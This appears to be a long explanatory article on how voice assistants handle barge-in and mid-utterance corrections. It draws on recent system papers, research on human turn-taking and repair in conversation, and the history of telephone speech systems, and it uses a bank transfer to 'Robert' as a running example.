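# Barge-in and mid-utterance correction in real-time voice assistants

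## What happens when a user cuts in on a voice assistant

A voice assistant takes spoken requests and answers aloud. Many can also do tasks for the user, such as looking something up, booking a table or paying a bill. People interrupt assistants much as they interrupt each other, to stop an answer that has gone on too long, ask for something else, or take back what they just said. Engineers call it barge-in when the user starts speaking while the assistant is speaking. In a mid-utterance correction, the user changes or takes back part of a request before finishing it, as in "to New York, no, Boston". Both are common. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), which announced a new voice model for ChatGPT, reported that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, including through dictation.

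### One request at three moments

*A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (van Dam, 2025) gives the example of a banking app user who says "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" and then "No 40". How hard the correction is to handle depends mostly on when it arrives.

A user may correct a request while still making it, as in "Transfer 50 euros to Robert, no, 40." The assistant is silent at that point, so it has nothing to stop. But if the software takes the short gap before "no" for the end of the request, it will start answering, or paying, with the wrong amount. If it waits, it must still work out that 40 replaces 50. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) allows an assistant extra time before it answers a turn whose last words change what the user needs. Its example is a request for a flight to Sydney that ends with the user deciding to sort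 out the hotel first.

Suppose the assistant is reading the request back: "Transferring 50 euros to Robert, from your savings..." and the user says "No, 40" over it. This is a barge-in. The microphone picks up both voices at once, and the assistant has to detect the user's, stop speaking, and change the amount while keeping Robert as the recipient. It should then confirm 40 euros and name the account, because the user interrupted before hearing that part in full.

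In the last case the bank has already sent the money. The words are the same, but changing a number in memory no longer helps. The assistant has to find out whether the bank can cancel or recall the payment, tell the user if it can't, and perhaps offer to ask Robert for 10 euros back. It could also get things badly wrong by treating "no, 40" as a fresh order, in which case Robert ends up with 90. (Stale execution is the term for an irreversible action carried out with a value the user has since corrected.)

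Between them, the three cases call for six jobs:

1. Hear the user over the assistant's own voice.
2. Judge whether the sound claims the floor, meaning the right to speak at that moment.
3. Stop talking.
4. Revise the task state, which is what the assistant currently takes the user to want, including every constraint given so far.
5. Undo or amend any action that has begun.
6. Resume at the right place, without repeating what the user already heard.

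*IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for a caller who interrupts an insurance agent to say that the address was a work address, not a home address. The list omits the fifth job because IHBench scores what the assistant says next, not what it has already done.

### The parts of a voice assistant

The older design, the cascaded system, runs three models in series. A speech recogniser turns sound into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI describes its responses as slow and stilted, with information lost between models. Later assistants often use a single model that takes in and produces sound, which preserves tone and pacing that a transcript omits.

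Smaller components run alongside these models. A voice activity detector (VAD) detects whether a stretch of audio contains speech, without needing to identify any words. A turn detector, also outside the main model, determines when the user has finished or has cut in. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that it often errs because guessing too soon cuts the user off, while guessing too late makes the reply feel sluggish. Engineers have been tuning that compromise since the telephone systems of the 1990s.

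Echo cancellation handles the first job on the list. The assistant's voice travels from the loudspeaker through the room and into the microphone, where a VAD would count it as speech. The canceller has a copy of the outgoing audio. It estimates how the loudspeaker and the room have altered that audio and subtracts the estimate from the microphone signal, which should leave only the user's voice. The subtraction is never perfect, and leftover echo can make an assistant interrupt itself. A canceller that removes too much can also remove the user's quiet "no". Headphones avoid most of the problem.

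To do anything beyond talking, the model makes a tool call, which is a request to other software to look something up or carry out an action. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, a guide for developers, describes the sequence. The developer gives the model a list of available functions. When the model calls one, it produces the function's name and arguments, here something like "transfer, Robert, 50". The developer's program then runs the function to move the money and returns the result, and the model speaks again. There is a gap, sometimes a very short one, between the moment the model writes "50" and the moment the bank's software acts on it. A correction that arrives in that gap can still be easy to make because the money hasn't moved.

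A half-duplex system either listens or speaks, while a full-duplex system does both at once. Many turn-based assistants blur this distinction by allowing barge-in. The large model takes in nothing while it speaks, but a voice activity detector (VAD) keeps monitoring the microphone and cuts the output when it detects a voice. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a system responds to every overlap by quickly handing the turn to the user, so it cannot distinguish an interruption from a murmur of agreement. GPT-Live is full-duplex, and the model itself processes incoming sound while it talks. OpenAI says the model can decide many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool.

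### Kinds of overlap

An assistant that listens while it speaks can respond differently to different sounds, but listening alone doesn't determine how it should respond to each one. The table lists six things a user might say while the assistant is reading back the transfer to Robert.

| Kind of overlap | Example | Right reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraction | "Stop, don't send anything." | Fall silent, drop the whole request, cancel any payment in progress and report whether that worked. |
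| Partial retraction | "No, 40." | Fall silent, change the amount, keep everything else, confirm the new amount. |
| Added constraint | "And not before Friday." | Give way, keep every existing detail, add the date. |
| Change of topic | "Wait, what's my balance?" | Fall silent, answer the question, hold the transfer unsent. |
| Backchannel (a short signal of listening) | "Mm-hm." | Keep talking and change nothing. |
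| Speech meant for someone else | "Anna, the door's open." | Keep talking and change nothing. |

The broadest division is between speech the assistant must act on and speech it must ignore. *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), which describes a research competition, sorts its recordings this way, calling the two groups "interruption" and "rejection". Lu and colleagues use a finer scheme that describes each moment by its timing, the user's intent and the response it requires. These have five, seven and six possible values, which gives 210 combinations, most of them impossible or redundant. Separating the three is the useful part of their scheme, because "No, 40" has the same intent in all three versions of the transfer but the right response differs.

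The kinds of interruption are not always easy to tell apart. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that follow typed instructions on websites, separates a revision, which corrects a mistake, from a retraction, which removes a detail without replacing it. In these terms, "No, 40" is a revision and "forget the reference, just send it" is a retraction. Both change one part of the request and keep the rest, so the table lists them in one row. A bare "stop" is harder to classify because it may mean "stop talking" or "stop the transfer". If the assistant chooses the wrong meaning, it either sends money the user meant to keep or cancels a payment the user still wanted.

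The sources disagree about what the assistant should do when a user changes the topic. Dong and colleagues want it to follow the user to the new subject and leave the old answer unfinished. Salimi and colleagues want it to handle the new request and then steer the conversation back. They probably disagree because they have different settings in mind. Someone who interrupts a chat about the weather to ask where the other speaker is from has no task to return to, but a caller halfway through a bank transfer still has to complete it.

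The assistant should usually keep talking through backchannels such as "mm-hm". Dong and colleagues also include a brisk "Yeah. Yeah.", which suggests that the assistant should shorten what remains, and a doubtful "Hmm?", which suggests that it should put the point more simply. In both cases it should keep speaking. With payments, the meaning of "mm-hm" depends on timing. If the assistant has just asked "Shall I send it?", the sound is an answer, but two seconds earlier it would only have shown that the user was listening. For control rooms where commands have serious effects, Van Dam recommends that the system state how it has understood a request and act only after explicit confirmation, which works only if the assistant can distinguish a yes from a sign of listening.

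Speech to a third person can contain any words, including ones that sound like a correction, such as "no, 40" said to a child who has asked for a bus number. Some of the cues that the user is addressing someone else are acoustic. To imitate a user who turns away from the device, *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025), a set of test recordings, lowers the voice by 8 decibels, weakens the frequencies above 4 kilohertz and adds two faint echoes. It does not make these changes to genuine interruptions. If the user speaks to someone else while still facing the phone, the acoustic cue is missing and the assistant has to rely on meaning alone.

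Some interruptions don't change the task. *What Did I Just Say?* (2026), on training speech models to keep track of their own output, lists eight common kinds, including disagreement and a request for a simpler explanation. IHBench adds impatient callers and callers who object to giving out information over the phone. In all of these cases, the transfer to Robert can stay the same, but the assistant has to change how it talks about it.

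### Revising, undoing and resuming

Once the assistant has identified a correction, it has to store it. *DuplexLedger* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) limits the assistant to four operations on a record of facts. WRITE adds a value ("50 euros"). UPDATE replaces one ("no, 40") and marks the old value as superseded. IGNORE rejects speech that doesn't belong in the record, such as an aside to Anna, and RETAIN leaves the record unchanged.

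They also describe a way to keep provisional values apart from committed ones. A small controller gives each proposed change a score:

$$g = p_{\text{addressed}} \times p_{\text{complete}} \times (p_{\text{write}} + p_{\text{update}}) \times c$$

The first two terms estimate how likely the user was to be speaking to the assistant and to have finished the thought. The bracket is the probability that the words add or replace a value, and $c$ is the controller's confidence. The assistant commits the change only if the score exceeds a set threshold. Because the terms multiply, one low value is enough to block the change. For example, invented values of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 give a score of about 0.69. If the user seems to be talking to someone else and the first term drops to 0.2, the score falls to about 0.15. An update must also come later than the old value and concern the same item. "Robert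 lent me 40 last week" contains a newer number but should not change the 50, because it concerns a different item.

The assistant also has to track whether a request changes the current action or starts a new one. Van Dam adds a field to the transfer function that marks a request as new and is "false" by default. With "No, 40", the field stays "false" and the assistant edits the transfer on the screen, while with "Also transfer 50 to Mary", it becomes "true" and the assistant opens another transfer. Recogniser errors are handled the same way, so if the assistant heard "Robin", "No, to Robert" is also an edit. None of this stops a job that is already running. OpenAI warns in its GPT-Live documentation that background work can continue after the caller interrupts, and leaves it to the developer's application to finish or cancel that work.

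A voice assistant produces speech faster than it plays it, which affects how it resumes after an interruption. When the user cuts in at "from your savings...", the rest of the sentence, including the arrival date, may already exist as text and as audio waiting on the phone. If that text stays in the transcript, the assistant will proceed as though the user had heard the date. OpenAI therefore gives developers a command that cuts the unplayed audio and deletes the unheard words from the model's transcript. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* also advises developers to track the transcript, the played audio and the progress of background work separately. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the same separation by requiring an assistant to keep track of what is running, what is done, what it has told the user and what it has yet to report.

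### Why stopping and understanding are separate abilities

A voice activity detector (VAD) can stop an assistant's playback when it detects a voice, without using a language model. A cough may also trigger it, causing a false stop, where playback ends for a sound that wasn't meant to interrupt. But to correct a value from 50 to 40, the assistant needs the user's words, the earlier conversation and the task state.

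The two also happen on different timescales. Stop latency is the time from the start of the user's barge-in to when the assistant falls silent, and Lu and colleagues put the target at roughly 200 milliseconds. In that time, a user saying "No, 40" has barely finished the "no" and hasn't said the number. The assistant therefore has to either stop based on a guess about what is coming or talk over the user while it gathers more evidence.

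Dong and colleagues score both stopping and recovery on "immediate execution" and "subsequent follow-through". For stopping, the assistant must first fall silent, then stay silent while the user continues. For recovery, it must first start speaking again, then give an answer that takes account of the interruption. An assistant could pass the first three of these checks without recognizing any of the user's words.

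Salimi and colleagues consider it worse for an assistant to stop and then ignore the correction than to keep talking, because talking over the user is annoying but recoverable, while ignoring the correction breaks the exchange. That seems right for the transfer, provided the assistant keeps listening while it talks, since otherwise it would also miss the "40".

An assistant may stop at once and reply "40, got it" without correcting the booking or payment itself. In systems where the voice model passes this work to a second model, the second model keeps using the old details unless the voice model passes on the correction. OpenAI's instructions for GPT-Live therefore require the voice model to hand over any correction to a booking already in progress.

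## How people take turns and correct themselves in speech: research from 1974 on

People talking to each other do most of the same jobs as a voice assistant. They judge when someone has finished, decide whether a sound is an attempt to take a turn, and work out which words a correction replaces, usually in well under a second. In the 1960s, a few American sociologists began working out how people do this by studying tape recordings of ordinary talk. Their field is now called conversation analysis. Psychologists and phoneticians later measured the timing and tested parts of the sociologists' account in the laboratory.

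### Who may speak next

The basic rules come from *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), by Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson. A speaker builds a turn out of units, and a unit can be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word such as "What?". Every unit reaches a point where it could be complete, which they call a transition-relevance place. A speaker who gets the floor has a right to one unit. At its possible end, three rules apply in order:

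1. If the speaker has chosen who goes next, for example by asking someone a question, that person has both the right and the duty to speak.
2. If the speaker has chosen nobody, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on.

If the speaker does go on, the three rules apply again at the next possible ending, and so on until someone else takes over.

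Suppose an assistant is saying "Transferring 50 euros to Robert, from your savings, arriving Friday." The sentence could end after "Robert", "savings" or "Friday", so a user who says "No, 40" straight after "Robert" is speaking at a point where the rules of human conversation allow it. The assistant's software still treats this as a barge-in because it hasn't finished playing the sentence.

The rules also explain why silence is hard to interpret. Sacks and colleagues separate a pause, which falls inside one person's turn, from a gap, which falls between two people's turns, but a silence can change from one to the other. If a user says "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" and stops, the silence looks like a gap. If the user then adds "no, 40", it becomes a pause.

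To take turns smoothly, listeners must be able to tell in advance where a unit will end. Sacks and colleagues concluded that they can, because the next speaker regularly starts right at the end of a word or phrase without waiting to find out whether more is coming. Grammar partly helps listeners predict the end. For example, a sentence that opens with "if" will need a second clause. The 1974 paper left open how listeners predict the end when grammar isn't enough.

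*Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reviews later experiments that partly explain how listeners know when a turn will end. In one, listeners heard turns from Dutch conversations and pressed a button when they expected each turn to end. They did as well with the pitch flattened as with the normal recording, but much worse when the experimenters masked the words. This suggested that intonation was unimportant, but a second team found that the sound of a word can make listeners expect an ending. They took a word from the end of a short question like "So you're a student?" and spliced it into the middle of a longer one like "So you're a student at Radboud University?" Listeners often pressed the button too early, at "student". The flattened recordings in the first experiment had kept the length of each syllable, so they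 still carried some of the cues to the ending. People seem to use the words and the sound together to predict when a turn will end, while a voice activity detector (VAD) uses neither.

### Why a gap of 200 milliseconds implies prediction

*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) timed replies to questions in ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages. Replies to yes-or-no questions came on average 208 milliseconds after the question ended, according to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations* (Heldner and Edlund, 2010) measured about 61,000 changes of speaker in Dutch, Scottish English and Swedish. The most common interval in all three was a gap of about 200 milliseconds.

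Levinson and Torreira calculated that people reply too quickly to be waiting for silence. Consonants such as p, t and k contain silences of up to 180 milliseconds, so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds of silence to know that a speaker has stopped. The fastest possible vocal reaction, a single vowel prepared beforehand, takes another 200 milliseconds, or about 350 if the listener has to choose between two prepared answers. A reply triggered by silence would therefore begin 400 to 550 milliseconds after the speaker stopped, even with the words ready.

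Preparing speech usually takes longer than the gap between turns. People take about 600 milliseconds to start naming a picture, and about 1,500 to start a sentence describing a simple scene. To begin answering 200 milliseconds after a question ends, a person therefore has to start planning about 400 milliseconds before it ends for a one-word answer, and about 1,300 milliseconds before for a full sentence. In the English telephone calls that Levinson and Torreira analysed, an average stretch of speech lasted only 1,680 milliseconds, so a listener planning a full sentence would be preparing it through most of that stretch.

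In a quiz experiment that supports this, participants answered questions while researchers recorded their brain activity. Some questions made the answer clear early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") and others only at the end ("Which character from the famous movies, is also called 007?"). Activity linked to producing speech appeared within half a second of the moment the answer became clear, even when much of the question was still to come. It did not appear in the same way when participants only had to remember the questions.

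Heldner and Edlund dispute part of this argument. Between 41 and 45 per cent of the intervals they measured were gaps longer than 200 milliseconds, which they consider long enough for a listener to react to the end of speech or to the intonation just before it. Levinson and Torreira reply that 200 milliseconds is too low a threshold, for the reasons above, and that 70 to 82 per cent of the same intervals were under 500 milliseconds. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Heldner and Edlund also suspect that people predict what a speaker will say, though not exactly when the speaker will stop. In Levinson and Torreira's model, the listener uses prediction to plan a reply early, holds it back, and releases it on hearing cues in the last half-second of the turn, so the release can be a reaction.

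*Overrated gaps* (2022) points out a problem with the measurements, which often treat every unbroken stretch of speech as a turn. In the three collections of transcripts it examined, many stretches were only one or two words long, too short for the other person to plan a full answer. Speakers were often continuing something they had been saying before. A short gap after "yeah" therefore reveals little about how fast anyone can reply. Neither the quiz experiment nor the timed answers to questions have this weakness.

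Silence alone is a poor way for a machine to judge whether a speaker has finished. Heldner and Edlund found that pauses within one person's speech tend to last longer than gaps between speakers. In the Swedish recordings, the median pause was 640 milliseconds and the median gap was 520. Many speech systems of the time waited for 500 milliseconds of silence before deciding that the user had finished. In those recordings, 51 per cent of the gaps would have triggered that rule, but so would 60 per cent of the pauses, when the speaker was about to continue.

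It is still unclear how universal the timing of turns is. Sacks and colleagues thought their rules held well beyond English, but their evidence was little more than their own recordings, reports on Thai and a New Guinea creole, and the judgement of other linguists. Stivers and colleagues found that speakers of all ten languages they studied avoided overlap and kept silences short, though the averages ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. *Expanded transition spaces*, on the Australian language Garrwa, reports an average of 750 milliseconds between question and answer, but from only 62 cases and with different methods. *Human turn-taking development* cites an investigation of 24 languages with an average of 59 milliseconds. The tendency to avoid long silences and long overlaps looks general, but no particular number of milliseconds does, so a turn detector tuned to one language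 could easily respond too early or too late in another.

### Who corrects whom

In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks set out how people fix problems in speech. They use the term "repair" instead of "correction" because there need not be a mistake. A speaker searching for a name is repairing, and so is one who says "the bell r- the doorbell rang", even though "bell" was right.

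They distinguish who starts a repair from who completes it, which gives four combinations. The examples come from their recordings, with the spelling tidied.

| Who starts the repair | Who completes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | The speaker | "...this year, I mean this quarter" |
| A listener | The speaker | "Is Al here today?" "Yeah." "He is?" "Well, he was." |
| The speaker | A listener | A speaker can't think of a man's first name, and a listener supplies "Dan Watts". |
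| A listener | A listener | "...just playing around." "Fooling around." |

The first kind is by far the most common. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, by which they mean a feature of how conversation is structured, not what anyone wants. The speaker gets the first chances to make a correction, during the turn and then just after it. Listeners mostly wait for the next turn, and even then they often just say "Huh?", "Who?" or "Met whom?", which leaves the speaker to make the correction.

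The speaker gets one more chance to correct a misunderstanding after hearing the reply. In one recording, a speaker called Annie asks which are closed and which are open, and the other person starts pointing them out. Annie then says, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." Neither of them could have noticed the misunderstanding before the reply.

The transfer to Robert fits this scheme. In "Transfer 50 euros to Robert, no, 40", the user starts and completes the repair within a single turn. When the user says "No, 40" over the assistant's read-back, the same words could mean either that the user said 50 and then changed their mind, or that the user said 40 and the assistant misheard. The amount should be 40 either way, but in the second case the assistant has reason to doubt the rest of what it heard, including the name.

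Listeners also start repair often. In 2015, Dingemanse and colleagues found that they do so about once every 1.4 minutes across twelve languages, a figure Abbaschian (2026) cites in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*. A voice assistant that users had to correct that often would be no worse in this respect than a person, provided the corrections worked.

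### The parts of a self-repair

In 1983 the psychologist Willem Levelt divided self-repairs into parts, and in 1994 Elizabeth Shriberg refined the scheme for work on speech recognition. In "this year, I mean this quarter", the part to be replaced is "this year". The speaker breaks off right after it, at the interruption point. "I mean" is the editing term, which signals the change, and "this quarter" is the replacement.

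That case is easy because the replacement repeats "this", which lines it up with the words it replaces. In the two made-up requests below, the replacement lines up less neatly.

| | "Transfer 50 euros to Robert, no, 40." | "Send the invoice to Anna, no, send it to Mark." |
|---|---|---|
| Part to be replaced | "50" | "Send the invoice to Anna" |
| Interruption point | After "Robert" | After "Anna" |
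| Editing term | "no" | "no" |
| Replacement | "40" | "send it to Mark" |
| Discard | The amount of 50 | Anna as the recipient |
| Keep | The transfer, the currency and Robert | The invoice |
| Final request | Transfer 40 euros to Robert | Send the invoice to Mark |

In the first request, "to Robert" comes between the part to be replaced and the interruption point, so software that deleted everything from "50" up to "no" would lose the recipient. In the second, the replacement is a complete instruction, but its "it" refers to "the invoice", which occurs only in the earlier words. Software that discarded those words could not determine what "it" refers to. The assistant therefore has to cancel part of what the user said while keeping it available for reference, and software that revises partial input has to do this before the sentence is over.

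The editing term is optional, and corrections are harder to recognize without it. *SpokenUS* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user for testing voice assistants that hesitates and corrects itself in ways based on Shriberg's work. In one example, "book it for Monday, Tuesday", Tuesday replaces Monday, but the written words could equally mean both days. The paper also includes requests in which the speaker starts again ("book a ta- I'd like a table") and plain repetitions ("I want I want a single room"), where there is nothing to update.

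Longer utterances are more likely to contain these disturbances, and earlier studies found that people stumble more over precise information such as names and phone numbers. Lee and colleagues therefore place most of the disturbances they add close to the values in a request. That is the worst place for an assistant, because a stumble over an account number, unlike one over "please", might cause an error.

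### Backchannels and overlapping speech

The linguist Victor Yngve introduced the term "backchannel" in 1970. Levinson and Torreira describe a backchannel as a way of passing up a chance to take a turn. It may overlap the other person's speech without anyone treating it as an intrusion.

Other overlaps follow from the turn-taking rules. The first person to start gets the turn, so two people may aim for the same opening and begin together. Speakers also stretch a last syllable, or add "sir" or "dear" after a sentence that already sounded finished, and overlap with a well-timed reply. Sacks and colleagues expected these overlaps to be common and short, because they happen where the first speaker was about to stop.

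Whether overlap amounts to interruption depends partly on what one counts. Heldner and Edlund found overlap at about 40 per cent of speaker changes and concluded that people do not strictly aim to talk one at a time. Levinson and Torreira examined 38 hours of English telephone calls and found it at 30 per cent of changes. Yet both people were talking during only 3.8 per cent of the recorded time, and the median overlap at a change of speaker lasted 205 milliseconds. Of 200 overlaps they looked at closely, 73 per cent involved a backchannel or a brief word of agreement. (In one of the others, a caller was talking to someone else in the room.)

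That seems to settle the narrower question. People often speak at the same time, and usually nobody is trying to take the floor. An assistant that stopped talking at every overlap in calls like these would often stop unnecessarily.

When two people do want the floor, they settle it very quickly. According to Emanuel Schegloff's 2000 account, which Levinson and Torreira summarise, the speakers compete syllable by syllable, slowing down, getting louder or repeating a word until one of them drops out. Real contests seem to be rare. Of the 200 overlaps, 8 per cent included repeated syllables or words, and about 20 per cent included an abandoned turn.

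The first person to start speaking doesn't always get the turn. In one of Sacks and colleagues' recordings, a visitor remarks that the place looks different. One person begins "You have to see all our new..." but stops when another, starting later, asks "It does?" Sacks and colleagues explain that fixing a problem of understanding takes priority, so a late starter who is clearly doing that may get the turn. By the same reasoning, a user who cuts in with "No, 40" has a better claim to the turn than one who cuts in with a remark about the weather, even if both start at the same moment and volume.

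### Evidence that the other person understood

The psychologist Herbert Clark gave the name "grounding" to the process by which people in conversation make sure they understand each other. On his account, what someone says becomes shared only once both people have evidence, good enough for what they are doing, that the listener has understood it. When giving a phone number, for example, speakers often say a few digits, wait for the listener to confirm them, and then say the next few. Lee and colleagues, citing Clark and Susan Brennan's 1991 work, build this habit into their simulated user.

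"Mm-hm" suggests that the listener heard something, but a full reply reveals much more because, as Sacks and colleagues point out, a speaker's turn normally shows how that speaker understood the previous one. If an assistant answers a request to send money with "Okay", the user learns almost nothing about whether it heard 40 or 14, whereas "40 euros to Robert" lets the user check both the amount and the recipient.

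### Where machines differ

An assistant doesn't need 600 milliseconds to find a word, so it isn't subject to the limits that shape human timing. But answering instantly may not be best, because in informal tests in Heldner and Edlund's laboratory, people sometimes found very short gaps before a computer's reply highly disturbing. Slow replies can cause a different problem. Between people, a silence of 700 milliseconds or more after a request or invitation often comes before a refusal, and *Whose turn is it anyway?*, a paper on video calls with a delay, notes that speakers may treat the silence itself as a refusal. A user might take an assistant's delay for reluctance, or might just think the connection is bad. Lee and colleagues use a figure from human conversation, training their simulated user to recognise the end of a turn from its last 240 milliseconds.

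People also seem to correct machines less than they correct each other. Abbaschian cites a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to start a repair when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent. If a friend reads back an amount and hears no objection, the amount is probably right. The lack of an objection is weaker evidence when an assistant reads the amount back, which matters most when the next step is a payment.

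The habit of waiting may not carry over to assistants either. Sacks and colleagues found that listeners hold back a correction until the speaker's turn is complete. In the telephone calls, the wait was usually short because people spoke in stretches of less than two seconds on average. An assistant may talk for much longer without leaving an opening, and a user who waited for it to finish could be too late to stop the transfer.

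## Telephone systems and the first voice assistants, 1990s to 2022: separate detectors and revisable input

In the 1990s, businesses began answering telephone calls with speech recognisers. At first, callers had to wait for a recorded prompt, such as a list of options, to finish before they could speak. This was tedious for regular callers, who knew the options and could already interrupt a keypad menu by pressing a key. Engineers let them interrupt by speaking too, by adding a detector that ran during the prompt and could stop it when the caller spoke. Later voice assistants on phones and smart speakers mostly kept this arrangement.

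### Talking over a recorded prompt

To let a caller talk over a prompt, the system first removes the prompt's echo from the incoming sound. A detector then checks the remaining sound for speech. If it finds any, the system stops the prompt and passes the caller's words to the recogniser.

Echo was a serious problem on telephone lines, where part of the outgoing prompt comes back mixed with the caller's voice. Ng's 1996 patent application, *Method and apparatus for facilitating speech barge-in*, used the energy of the prompt and of the leftover echo to detect a caller. Intel's patent *Voice barge-in in telephony speech recognition* estimates how late the prompt's echo arrives, then subtracts the echo. Nuance's *Using barge-in*, a manual for a telephone platform, describes a cruder safeguard. Leftover echo is strongest at the beginning of a call, so the platform requires a louder sound at first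 and gradually lowers the threshold. A soft-spoken caller is therefore more likely to fail when interrupting the first prompt.

By 2004, developers could choose what counted as an interruption. In March of that year, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) released VoiceXML 2.0, a language for writing telephone dialogues (Cover Pages, 2004). VoiceXML applications later handled millions of calls a day, according to Speech Technology's *W3C Advances the VoiceXML 2.1 Specification to Candidate Recommendation*. VoiceXML 2.0 has two settings for barge-in. With "speech", the prompt stops as soon as the platform detects speech or a key press, whatever the caller says. With "hotword", it stops only when the caller's words completely match a grammar, a set of phrases the developer has told the system to accept.

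A bank's read-back would stop for "No, 40" if it was set to "speech", but it could also stop for a cough. If it was set to "hotword", it would keep playing through the cough, but also through "No, 40" unless the developer had included that phrase.

Stopping late also causes errors. The W3C specification warns of a "stutter" effect, in which callers who think the system hasn't heard them break off and start again. Speech Technology's *Successful Applications Are the Combination of Technology and Craft* gives the example of a caller who says "bill... bill payment". The system rejects this and plays an error message because its grammar contains "bill payment" but not the stuttered version. Barkan (2004), an engineer at Cisco, expected "speech" to be the more common default for this reason. Smart speakers later took the opposite approach. To interrupt Amazon's Alexa mid-answer, a user normally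 had to say "Alexa" first, which kept household noise from interrupting the answer but meant that "No, 40" alone had no effect.

Some prompts did not allow interruption. Nuance advises developers to turn barge-in off for crucial error messages and advertisements, and also lets them turn it off for only the first few seconds of a prompt.

### Recovering from a false stop

In *Intelligent Barge-in in Conversational Systems* (2000), Ström and Seneff worked on MIT telephone systems that gave weather, flight and traffic information. Their software reacted to a sound before checking whether it was a real interruption. Once the caller had finished, it accepted the interruption only if the recogniser's confidence score was high enough and the language component could interpret the words. A cough would usually fail this check, but only after it had disturbed the prompt.

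Ström and Seneff tried two ways of recovering. In the first, the system lowered the prompt's volume when it detected speech and restored it if the check failed. After one second of overlap it stopped the prompt entirely, because even a quiet prompt made the caller's speech harder to recognise. People who tried this method informally found it rather artificial. In the second, the system stopped the prompt at once and, if the check failed, played "um" and resumed from the last phrase boundary. A bank assistant using it would say something like "from your sav... um, from your savings account". Some users found this amusing, but they understood it without explanation. Ström and Seneff reported no measurements of either method.

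When a caller tried to interrupt a protected prompt, the system tripled the prompt's amplitude and boosted its high frequencies for a second and a half, like a person raising their voice to keep talking.

*Continuously Predicting and Processing Barge-in During a Live Spoken Dialogue Task* (Selfridge, Arizmendi and colleagues, 2013) tested resuming interrupted prompts with real callers to a bus information line in Pittsburgh. A standard system, which took 1,027 calls, stopped whenever it detected speech and asked for a bus route again if it couldn't understand the caller. A new system, which took 892 calls, scored each partial recognition result on how likely it was to remain unchanged, and paused the prompt only if the score reached a threshold. If no good results followed, or the final one made no sense, it resumed the prompt from slightly before the break without asking the caller anything.

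The threshold started at zero and rose by 0.17 each time the system had to resume a paused prompt, since a resumption suggested a noisy room. It fell slowly as prompts played without a pause. In one example, the partial results from background noise scored between 0.078 and 0.193, and those from a caller saying "sixty one A" scored between 0.396 and 0.542. After two resumptions the threshold would be 0.34, which separates the noise from the speech. After a third it would be 0.51, and the system would ignore all but one of the caller's results.

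The system could interpret only 36 of every 100 apparent interruptions in these calls. A voice activity detector (VAD) alone would have paused the prompt for all 100. The threshold avoided 25 of the 64 useless pauses, but it also missed 10 of the 36 useful ones, and the system then answered those callers only after they had finished speaking.

The clearest result was that callers whose interruptions the system didn't understand hung up during that part of the task 48 per cent of the time with the standard system and 33 per cent with the new one. Where no such interruption occurred, the rates were 8.4 and 7.6 per cent. The comparison was imperfect because the standard system disabled barge-in at some points, but callers seem to have minded a needless "Sorry, say a bus route" more than a brief break in the prompt.

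Selfridge and colleagues justify resuming the prompt by arguing that it matters more than speech the system can't understand, which the caller can easily repeat. That seems reasonable for bus times, but less so when an assistant is reading back a payment, because the speech it can't understand may be a muffled "stop".

### What each detector setting costs

A detector typically has three settings. The speech threshold is how loud or voice-like a sound must be to count as speech, and the minimum duration is how long it must last. The trailing silence is how long the user must be quiet before the system treats the turn as finished.

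Ström and Seneff's detector examined sound in 50-millisecond steps. It marked a step as speech if both its energy and its periodicity, the regular vibration of a voice, exceeded a threshold. This method detects vowels well but misses most soft or unvoiced consonants. For example, "stop" begins with two unvoiced consonants, so the detector would probably react only at the vowel. To recover the missing consonants for the recogniser, the detector added 200 milliseconds of sound at each end of an utterance. It also bridged gaps of up to 900 milliseconds. Raising the threshold excludes more background sound, such as a television in the next room, but also more quiet speech.

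The effect of the minimum duration is easiest to see with numbers. The lengths of the three sounds below are invented but plausible.

| Minimum duration | Cough (200 ms) | "No" (300 ms) | "Mm-hm" (400 ms) | Earliest possible stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | False stop | Stops | False stop | 100 ms |
| 250 ms | Plays on | Stops | False stop | 250 ms |
| 350 ms | Plays on | Misses it | False stop | 350 ms |
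| 450 ms | Plays on | Misses it | Plays on | 450 ms |

Each increase in the required duration removes some false stops but delays every genuine one by the same amount. With the setting in the last row, stopping takes more than twice the target of about 200 milliseconds. Duration can filter out short noises, but it can't identify what the user meant. No setting in the table stops playback for "no" and continues it through "mm-hm", because "no" is shorter.

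Telephone products still offer much the same choice. In sipgate's developer manual, *Barge In Best Practices*, an assistant can either stop on any voice within 20 to 100 milliseconds or wait until the recogniser has produced at least three characters. Taken literally, the second option means the assistant would keep talking if a caller said only "no", which has two characters.

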